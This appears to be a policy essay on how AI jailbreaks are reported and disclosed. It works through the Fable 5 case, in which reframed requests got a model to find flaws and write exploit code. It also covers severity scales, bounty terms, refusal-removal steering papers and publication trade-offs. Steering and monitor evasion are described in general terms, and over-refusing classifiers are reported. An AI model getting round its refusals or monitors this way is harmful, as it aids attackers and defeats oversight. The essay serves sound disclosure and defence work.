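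The first round of talks ended on 16 June without agreement. Ten days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that public access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July.

### What officials alleged and what tests showed

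Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did similar work when the researchers described the job differently. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

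Anthropic's own description changed a little. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the controls ended, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which is more serious for a safeguard to let through.

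Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (a relative of the open-weight Kimi K2), could find the same flaws. At least eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, what Amazon extracted added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got it from another model without a jailbreak.

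These tests cover only the outputs in Amazon's report. They don't show whether the same technique would have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code, which a government worried about the model's abilities would want to know. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the jailbreak as minor, and outsiders can't check its account against Amazon's report.

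The government has told the public much less. Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* repeats this claim and cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Sacks's claim and the suspicion both remain allegations, and Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion.

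The jailbreak may also have triggered the order without being its main cause. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organisations access to its Mythos models. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

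Moussouris argued in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model that can repair code and test the repair has to be able to recognise flaws. The argument was partly right. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worth making. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders.

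### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to determine its level.

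- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One already online gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

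If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic found that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak that took Anthropic's product offline for nearly three weeks would rate CJS-0. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but a company's draft scale that gives this result deserves some suspicion. The weak point is the choice of comparison, because whoever decides which tools count as "already available" largely decides the score.

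Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Ratings will also fall as open-weight models improve, because a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to write certain exploits rates lower once people can download a model that writes them. The lower score is useful for deciding whether to withdraw the hosted model, but it isn't good news, because it means the exploits have become easier to get.

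Because of the discoverability score, a jailbreak gets a lower rating if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it on social media. This makes sense if the score measures how urgently a company must act, but less sense if companies later use it to decide how much to pay researchers.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that software companies use. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it could plausibly maintain a shared scale, though the scale would then belong to the companies whose models it covers.

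### How software security handles a flaw

The people who find software flaws and the companies that own the software argued for years about when to publish the flaws. They compromised on coordinated disclosure.

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer group responsible for the software.
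3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and prepares a repair. The finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, called an embargo.
4. The vendor releases the repair, and users install it.
5. The finder and the vendor publish an account of the flaw, with credit to the finder. If the embargo runs out before there is a repair, the finder can usually publish anyway.

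The deadline prevents a vendor from keeping a flaw secret by never repairing it, and the embargo gives users time to protect themselves before attackers can read about it.

Step 2 gets difficult when the vendor ignores the report or when the same flaw affects dozens of vendors. The finder can then report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the affected vendors, helps them agree on a publication date and publishes an advisory. It normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the vendors have fixed the flaw.

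AI companies follow these rules when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source programs for flaws, checks the findings with help from outside security firms, and then notifies the maintainers privately (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of waiting 30 days before sharing details of the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest.

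The Fable 5 repair took 18 days from the date of the order and would have fitted within either period. Amazon correctly began by telling Anthropic, but the government learned of the jailbreak while the two companies were still at step 3, before anyone had settled how serious it was. However, Anthropic regarded the behaviour as borderline and mostly harmless, and without government pressure it might have decided that nothing needed repair.

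### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

Most AI companies have no comparable arrangement for flaws in their own models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel, 40 per cent paid for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 8 per cent offered only a contact address. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific flaws.

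The 36 per cent figure makes the best-known developers look worse than they are, because the sample includes many companies that sell data-analysis platforms. Of those companies, 68 per cent had no channel, compared with 8 per cent of companies that provide models. But a company with a channel won't necessarily accept a jailbreak through it. The table shows how many times the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

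| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model or its design (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Planting instructions in a model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data, but they mostly exclude cases in which a user gets a model to produce something it shouldn't. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of them accepted reports of them. This is a small sample, and the figures date from August 2025. It may be more striking that the other 253 companies' policies didn't mention jailbreaks, so anyone who found one had to guess whether the company would accept a report.

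After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare the new programme with Anthropic's older one for jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the older programme's terms.

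| | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Biological-threat jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
| Payment | None | Up to $35,000 |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes |
| Publishing the finding | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Telling other affected companies | Yes | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent |

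Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation that put a price on jailbreaking the leading models. They think Anthropic treats cyber and biology differently because of outside pressure, since the government intervened only over cyber. Another possible reason is that a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can patch a recipe for a pathogen. That would justify keeping the model's answers and the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why, a year after a jailbreak is fixed, a researcher isn't allowed to say that it existed.

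OpenAI's programme for similar threats also places all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. These agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people to report the flaw separately to each affected company. But someone who submits a jailbreak to the biological programme has agreed not to tell other companies about it without permission.

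Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher who isn't accepted, or who won't sign, has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a public form for universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many harmful requests) that concern biological threats. The terms of its general security programme exclude jailbreaks but give an Anthropic address for reporting them. A reporting channel isn't much use, though, if nobody replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic response.

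Their other main complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testers has a motive to call a successful jailbreak minor, and a finder who disagrees usually can't see the grading rules. Even though FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, Gleave finds that the developers dispute severity and set their own timetable for repairs. Both men have an interest in better terms for people who do this work, but the contracts they complain about are public and contain the terms they describe.

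### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google's reasons are the most developed. According to Piao and colleagues, it told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Other companies say that the behaviour is expected, that it has no clear effect on security, or that nobody can reproduce it reliably. According to OpenAI's policy, some of these problems "cannot be fixed directly".

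The point about sessions makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not for serious misuse, because the victims of an attack are outside the session.

Google's stronger argument is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report bad answers through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could flag an answer but not describe the technique used to get it.

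The Fable 5 repair supports both sides to some extent. Anthropic blocked a reported technique in under three weeks, so a single report can lead to a quick and useful repair. But the repair covers only that technique and blocks honest users more often, and Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Google is right that the underlying weakness needs long-term work, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports in the meantime, just as a company that expects to find bugs in its software for decades still wants to hear about today's.

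Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies stay silent for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a report could later help someone prove negligence. The evidence is circumstantial, but this fear would explain why a company might prefer to leave reports unread rather than set up a formal programme to handle them.

### Proposals for a shared system

In 2025 a group of 34 researchers from AI, law and security proposed an industry-wide system for reporting flaws, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report naming the system, the time, the policy that the flaw violates, how to reproduce it and how often the bad output appears. Frequency matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because the same prompt may work once in three attempts or once in three hundred. Companies would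 promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including the sites that host models, and set the publication date.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute took a more cautious position at around the same time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed programmes for reporting ways around safeguards but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. They said that a developer should first deal with the weaknesses it already knows about, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a company will use the model.

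Part of the 2025 plan now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. People who find flaws can therefore use a coordinator with decades of experience instead of waiting for a new institution. The project is at an early stage, though, and CERT/CC can't force developers to respond.

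Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by narrowing their confidentiality agreements. Researchers would still keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or after a reasonable delay, and could warn governments and other affected companies at any time. Developers would publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an independent clearing house would take over receiving and grading reports, coordinate fixes across companies, pay finders from a common fund, and publish how long each developer takes to fix flaws.

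Some of the channels between companies already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a mechanism for its six members to share information about threats. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for published figures.

An independent grader might have helped in June, when Anthropic and a government already in dispute with it disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris gave an outside expert's view, but Anthropic had chosen whom to show the report. However, the clearing house would notify governments at the same time as developers, and in June the government took the product off the market after learning of a flaw that had not yet been repaired. A company that fears this will want fewer reports to reach officials, and so may some researchers who only wanted a classifier improved. A clearing house would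 therefore need governments to say in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before they act. Agreement on a severity scale would make that possible, but the administration that issued the June order had made no such commitment, and the later promises of closer cooperation came from Anthropic, not the government.

A clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. CERT/CC has faced the same problem with software flaws, but each of its entries loses most of its value once users install the patch. Entries about a model that nobody can patch would stay valuable as long as people used the model.

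### Findings that nobody can repair

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to repair the flaw and get the repair to users. Some research on activations meets this condition. If a researcher finds a way to evade the activation monitor on a hosted model, the operator can retrain the monitor, try the technique again and tell the researcher when it no longer works, all within an ordinary embargo. Xiong and colleagues' warning that harmless steering weakens refusal is harder to disclose this way, because outsiders rarely know which companies steer their products. A coordinator could still send the warning to every large operator a few weeks before publication.

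Unlike the Fable 5 jailbreak, the refusal direction is a property of many models from many developers. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline in an evening. Moussouris pointed out at the time that export controls can't reach foreign and open-weight models, and predicted that many would match Fable and Mythos within months. By September GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, and the government could not have recalled it by issuing an order to Z.ai.

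A private warning about such a property would also have to go to many people. Arditi and colleagues tested models from four families in 2024, so they could have written to four developers, but the finding applied just as well to models they had not tested. If each developer has a 3 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent with four developers and about 46 per cent with 20.

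There is also no obvious date for the embargo to end. For software, it usually ends when the patch is ready. The first quick edits to protect the refusal signal took more than two years to appear, so a 45-day embargo in 2024 would have ended with nothing repaired. A two-year embargo would have been worse, because it would have kept the finding from the people who eventually built the defences. They included an independent researcher and a team at a bank, whom a private notice to model developers would not have reached.

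Severity scales don't resolve this. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when no fix is near. That is sensible for a hosted model, because its operator can restrict access while looking for a fix. For weights that are already public, raising the score would show everyone that the problem is urgent without giving anyone a way to act on it.

Advance notice could still help, mainly with unreleased models. A developer that learns of a better way to remove refusals can try it on its next model, measure what the altered model can do, and then add a defence, delay the release or offer the model only as a hosted service. Advance notice is more useful now than in 2024 because the next model may be far more capable than those already public. A private warning during Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would have been much more useful than a paper published a month later.

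Hosting sites, which would receive reports under Longpre and Appel's plan, could also use the time to decide which altered models to accept before a large number arrive. If the models are good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' warning could also help the maintainers of widely used programs, who can patch their own code even though nobody can patch the model.

Notice would also give authors a second opinion on the risk. The 2024 team judged that language models at the time posed a relatively low risk of misuse. A developer knows things that outside researchers don't, such as its unreleased model's scores on tests of biological knowledge, and could tell them in confidence that their judgement would soon be out of date. The developer might exaggerate to delay an embarrassing paper, so the authors would need to keep the final decision and set the publication date before they ask. A few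 weeks would be enough for a developer to test a model nearly ready for release. A longer wait would mostly delay the outsiders who might build a defence.

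## What authors publish and what they hold back

Authors who have warned developers privately still have to decide what to put in the paper. Papers on steering usually explain this decision in an ethics statement, a paragraph or two near the end about how people could misuse the work and why the authors published it anyway. These statements have become similar, and some of their arguments are much weaker than others.

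### Six ethics statements

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the usual arguments. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (*COSMIC*, 2025) automated the choice of a refusal direction so that it no longer depends on spotting refusal phrases in a model's answers. Dang and Ngo (*Selective Steering*, 2026) looked for a way to steer small models without turning their output into gibberish. Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) compared the activations that researchers can use to compute a steering vector.

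Three more papers appeared in October 2026. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors from the examples developers used in a model's own safety training. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gave more weight to the examples that best express a concept. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) steered only briefly, at the start of an answer.

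| Paper | Defence in the ethics statement | Material the authors say they hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Success rates match existing methods; better control aids safety | None mentioned |
| Dang and Ngo | Needs access to the model's internals; public test requests; understanding aids safety | None mentioned |
| Ye and colleagues | Controlled diagnostics, not a recipe for deployment | None mentioned |
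| Bodin and colleagues | Needs access to the model; known technique; public test requests | Answers to harmful requests |
| Dixon and colleagues | Toxic text serves only for evaluation | Toxic text, which they do not intend to distribute |
| Zhu and Zhu | Controlled tests, with no claim that a steered model is safe | None mentioned |

At least four of the six teams released their code. None of them estimates in its statement what a misuser could do with the open-weight models available at the time, or mentions that anyone outside the team reviewed the decision to publish. Dang and Ngo urge readers to work under institutional oversight and ethical review but don't say whether they did so themselves.

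### How well the defences hold up

The argument about access is correct for hosted models, but every model the six teams steered was open-weight, so anyone could get the necessary access by downloading the same files.

This protection also weakens as open models improve. The Singapore Consensus estimates that the gap between open models and the best hosted ones has narrowed to several months, so a misuser can alter an open model that is roughly as capable as the best hosted ones were earlier in the year.

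Arguing that a technique is already known is a better defence, because it addresses marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds. But authors who use this defence have to persuade reviewers that they did something new, then argue in the ethics statement that nothing important is new. Both claims can be true if the new part doesn't help people misuse models.

The paper by Bodin and colleagues seems to give misusers little extra help. They scored each vector by the share of requests it could flip, from refusal to compliance or the reverse, at one or more of the strengths they tried. On Tülu 3 8B, an open model with public training data, vectors from the model's own safety examples averaged 0.96 out of 1, and vectors from other data sets averaged 0.89. However, the best of the other data sets scored 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the best of the model's own, so a misuser who had never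 read the paper could have used that data set and done almost as well.

The defence is weaker for Siu and colleagues. In ordinary conditions, their method's success rates were generally similar to those of older methods. But they present it as an advance because it also works on models that refuse in unusual wording or refuse everything, where methods that rely on the model's output fail. Comparing success rates only where both kinds of method work leaves out these models. The new method also automates the inspection that one older method required people to do by hand, so it takes less skill and patience to use.

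The standard of comparison has also moved. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues argued that their method added little to what further training could already do. By 2025 later authors could count that method as existing practice. If ten successive papers each cut the remaining work of altering a model by a fifth, every team can fairly call its contribution modest, but together they have removed about 90 per cent of the work.

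Using public test requests is sensible because other researchers can compare results, and reprinting questions without answers gives misusers very little. The drawback is scientific, since developers can train on public requests, and a model may then refuse those while complying with new ones. The case for publishing the requests also covers only the experiment's inputs.

Dang and Ngo write that they measured refusal rather than generating harmful content, but this doesn't match their results. Their main measure of control was the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, according to three automatic judges. On a Gemma model with two billion weights, one older steering method and the new one both eliminated refusals. One judge counted no harmful answers from the older method, which produced gibberish, and 86 out of 104 from the new one. Refusal rates alone would have shown no difference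 between the two methods, so the team had to generate harmful answers to support the paper's main claim.

Bodin and colleagues are more open about this, acknowledging that vectors which make a model refuse harmless requests can also make it comply with harmful ones. They release none of the model's responses to harmful requests, and where their appendix includes an example of compliance, they print only the first sentence. Readers can see that the model began to comply, but not whether it went on to give anything useful. For that, they have to trust the single model that judged the complete answers, and the team lists this reliance on one judge among its limitations. An outside reader could have checked a sample of the answers confidentially.

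Leaving harmful outputs out of a paper is worthwhile because it avoids publishing ready-made instructions, but it offers much less protection against someone who can run the experiment. Dixon and colleagues don't intend to distribute their toxic text, but they have released the code for steering the models, and anyone can use it to generate more.

The claim that understanding serves safety is hard to test, since almost any result might help somebody eventually. A reasonable check is whether the paper itself reports a protective result. For example, in one test by Dixon and colleagues, the share of a small Gemma model's output that a judge called toxic fell from 34 to 2 per cent, while the model's general-knowledge score fell from 55 to 52 per cent. Zhu and Zhu made models refuse more harmful requests, and found that brief steering kept much of the benefit and did less damage to other abilities.

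Siu and colleagues tried to restore refusals in five models that had lost them. Mild steering cut harmful compliance by 10 to 20 per cent with few extra refusals of harmless requests, but stronger steering sometimes made a model more compliant than before. Dang and Ngo's main tests of control measured only how far they could raise harmful compliance, and they hope others will develop the protective use.

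Ye and colleagues warn that people could use steering to induce unwanted styles, refusals or false answers. They don't mention weakening refusals, though they studied refusal. They steered only towards it, and steering in the opposite direction doesn't always have the opposite effect. But their main practical contribution is a general way to compute better steering vectors, and it isn't specific to harmless behaviours. With one standard technique, it raised the average success rate of steering in Gemma 2 9B from 29 to 86 per cent across several kinds of behaviour.

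Zhu and Zhu probably give the most accurate description of their work, though they defend themselves least. They write that steering can strengthen harmful behaviour as well as suppress it, and that their tests don't establish that a steered model is safe to deploy. This is more informative than a promise that the research will make AI safer, but it doesn't explain why they thought releasing the code was worth the risk.

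### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences don't require much more than this. NeurIPS rejects papers that don't include its checklist. In the version used in recent years, authors have to say whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped data sets. They can answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification.

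The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. They state that effective safeguards are difficult to provide, but that authors should make a good-faith effort. Answering no is not in itself a reason for rejection.

This leaves authors to decide whether their own work is high-risk. The question also covers only data and models. A team that releases a method for altering other people's models, along with the code, could answer "not applicable" and be literally correct. That is a large gap for research on refusal, where other people can use a method to alter thousands of models even if its authors release none. Adding methods and code to the question would be an easy improvement.

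Other parts of the checklist partly fill the gap. NeurIPS asks whether authors discuss harmful effects on society, and its guidelines mention restricting release and publishing defences alongside attacks as possible remedies. But it also asks whether authors provide the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. Authors can explain why they haven't, but they may worry that reviewers will prefer a paper with code. Reviewers are also mostly experts in machine learning, and may know no better than the authors how much a method would help someone planning an attack.

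### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish their work before research on refusal became the main example in that debate. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published the essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. The essay mostly discusses the possibility that such explanations would help companies build more powerful models faster than they would help anyone make models safe.

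There was some basis for this, because H3, a model design published in late 2022, was partly inspired by interpretability research on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. But publishing also has benefits, since it brings criticism, attracts new researchers and helps a young field gain credibility. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work. They proposed that authors weigh how much each finding would advance safety against how much it would advance capabilities. Findings with a high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and authors would publish the rest widely.

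The refusal direction would have passed this test easily, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. The test doesn't cover whether a finding makes existing abilities available to more people. In a 2024 review of the field, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves discussed both misuse and faster progress as risks.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues discuss publication mainly in terms of misuse. They say a detailed account of how a model refuses could help attackers write requests that don't activate its refusal mechanism. Attackers who know which internal features a monitor reads can try to avoid those too. The survey recommends withholding some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour without restricting the research itself.

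The survey also includes an example that shows the benefit of openness, although Barez and colleagues use it to make a different point. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how small networks solve a type of algebra problem. In 2024 a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one. The later teams could not have publicly corrected the first analysis if it had been kept private. Similarly, later teams studying refusal found several directions where the 2024 paper on refusal had described one. The algebra research involved no risk of misuse, however, so it helps to show that openness has benefits but not whether they outweigh the risks.

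Barez and colleagues want authors to withhold an analysis "when warranted", but they don't set a threshold or say who should decide. They also describe dual use as a challenge for responsible deployment. This framing fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, whose developers don't control deployment.

They also recommend that developers test a system, before deploying it, against attackers who know its safeguards completely. The result helps with the threshold. If a safeguard passes, publishing how it works carries little risk. If it fails, secrecy may give the developer time to improve it, so authors have a reason to wait. That would justify delaying publication while a hosted model is being repaired, but not withholding the details permanently. It would justify little delay for an open-weight model that nobody can repair.

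The value of leaving out details also depends on whether they apply to other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes what a component does from where it is in the model and when it appears during training. Trott studied components that attend to the previous fragment of text in nine separately trained versions of each of four small models. The components appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about two billion fragments, but their positions in the model varied considerably.

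These components have nothing to do with refusal, and the largest model had only 410 million weights. If the components behind refusal vary in the same way, knowing their exact positions would help an attacker with one model and few others. The general finding would carry over to other models much better, and authors can't leave it out and still have a paper.

### A hypothetical paper, item by item

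Suppose a university team finds a more reliable way to remove refusals from large open-weight models. On a model released two months ago, the method raises the share of 400 harmful requests that the model complies with from 4 to 88 per cent, and the model loses almost none of its ability. The developer knows about the method but can't change the copies already downloaded. The team has six things it could publish.

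Other scientists can't check a paper's main finding unless it is published, and developers need it to plan defences for their next models. But someone skilled who wanted to misuse the method could rebuild it from a good description. Restricting access would work only briefly, because the idea fits into a few sentences and reviewers, colleagues and the developer's staff would all know it. Researchers could wait a few weeks, then publish the size of the effect, the models tested and the explanation, leaving out the settings that took the most trial and error to find.

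Researchers who want to repeat the work need to know exactly what the team did, and having the code saves them days or weeks. Code also helps people who can run a program but couldn't write one, so releasing it does the most to increase the number of people who can use the method. The team could publish the part that scores answers and calculates statistics, which is harmless and would settle many disputes about the numbers. They could share the part that alters the model on request, but someone would have to judge the requests. Accepting only people with university addresses would exclude independent researchers such as Truong, who designed one of the first quick defences.

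A direction file for a model whose activations have 8,192 entries takes up about 16 kilobytes at the usual precision. Researchers would want the file to check exact figures, but they can recompute the direction if they have the code. Even if the team keeps the code private, a misuser could do almost as much with the file as with the code, though only on that model. The model's developer could use the file to test a monitor, but sharing it more widely in confidence would be risky because such a small file is easy to pass on.

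Anyone repeating the test needs the harmful requests it used, so if they come from a public collection, the team should name it. If specialists wrote new ones, the wording itself could give away harmful information, such as an unusual method of attack. Publishing them would also let developers train models on them, which would spoil the test. An independent organisation could keep the requests private, run them on models that researchers submit, and return only the scores.

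**The raw outputs.** Anyone who doubts the 88 per cent figure will want to see the answers, since judging models make mistakes, but publishing them would also give misusers the few that contain accurate instructions. Restricted access works well here because only a few people need to read the answers, and only once. If outside readers checked a random 200 of the 400 answers and agreed with the judging model on 93 per cent, the agreement rate for all 400 would very probably be within three points of that. The team could then publish the labels and the readers' assessment without the answers themselves.

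Almost nobody needs the research team's altered model, because another laboratory can make its own. Of everything the team could release, the model would help the most misusers, including those with no technical skill, and nobody could recall it after release. Reviewers who wanted to examine it could send it requests through a hosted interface, which the team would monitor and switch off afterwards.

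The six decisions affect one another. Anyone with all of the code, the public model and a suitable computer can produce the direction, new outputs and an altered copy of the model. A team that releases the code but holds back the outputs is therefore withholding them mainly from people who can't run the code. Releasing the code probably matters most for misuse, but of the six real teams, only Dang and Ngo discuss it in their ethics statement. They say they hope it will encourage collaboration on safety.

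A good objection to withholding the code is that free software for removing refusals already exists. If the hypothetical method were only slightly better than that software, withholding the code would inconvenience other researchers and protect almost no one. Withholding makes more sense if the method works on a capable model that existing tools can't alter, but even then someone else would probably rewrite the code from the paper within weeks or months.

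### Bird flu and cryptography

People in other fields have tried to withhold more than code. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made viruses that carried H5N1 bird flu genes and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people do. H5N1 had rarely infected humans, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

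Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the US government could find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them, including those monitoring flu in birds in many countries, who would want to know which mutations to look for.

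No such arrangement was ready in time. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that partial publication wasn't workable and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, one in May and the other in June. The attempt to withhold the details delayed publication by several months, during which flu researchers paused similar experiments and governments reviewed their rules.

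Anthropic and OpenAI went further in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

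It is too early to know whether this secret will last, but the companies can keep it more easily than the flu researchers could. The discoveries came from models that outsiders can't use, and the companies control what their staff publish. Academic careers depend on publishing, and Fouchier had already discussed his results at a conference in September 2011.

The most important difference is what defenders need to know. A bank can replace its old cryptography with the new standards without learning how the attack works, but someone checking a poultry flock for dangerous mutations has to know which mutations to look for. A warning without the method was therefore useful in cryptography, but much less so for flu. The switch to new standards also gives the companies a natural time to publish, although it can't protect older encrypted messages that attackers may have already recorded.

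In both cases, two groups made the discovery independently, so others may well do the same. Secrecy therefore helps most if defenders can act before that happens. But replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a vague warning may not persuade everyone to hurry.

Withholding details prevents outsiders from checking the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That confirmation is much better than relying on the companies alone, but independent mathematicians still can't look for mistakes, judge how close the attack is to being practical, or use it to develop a better defence.

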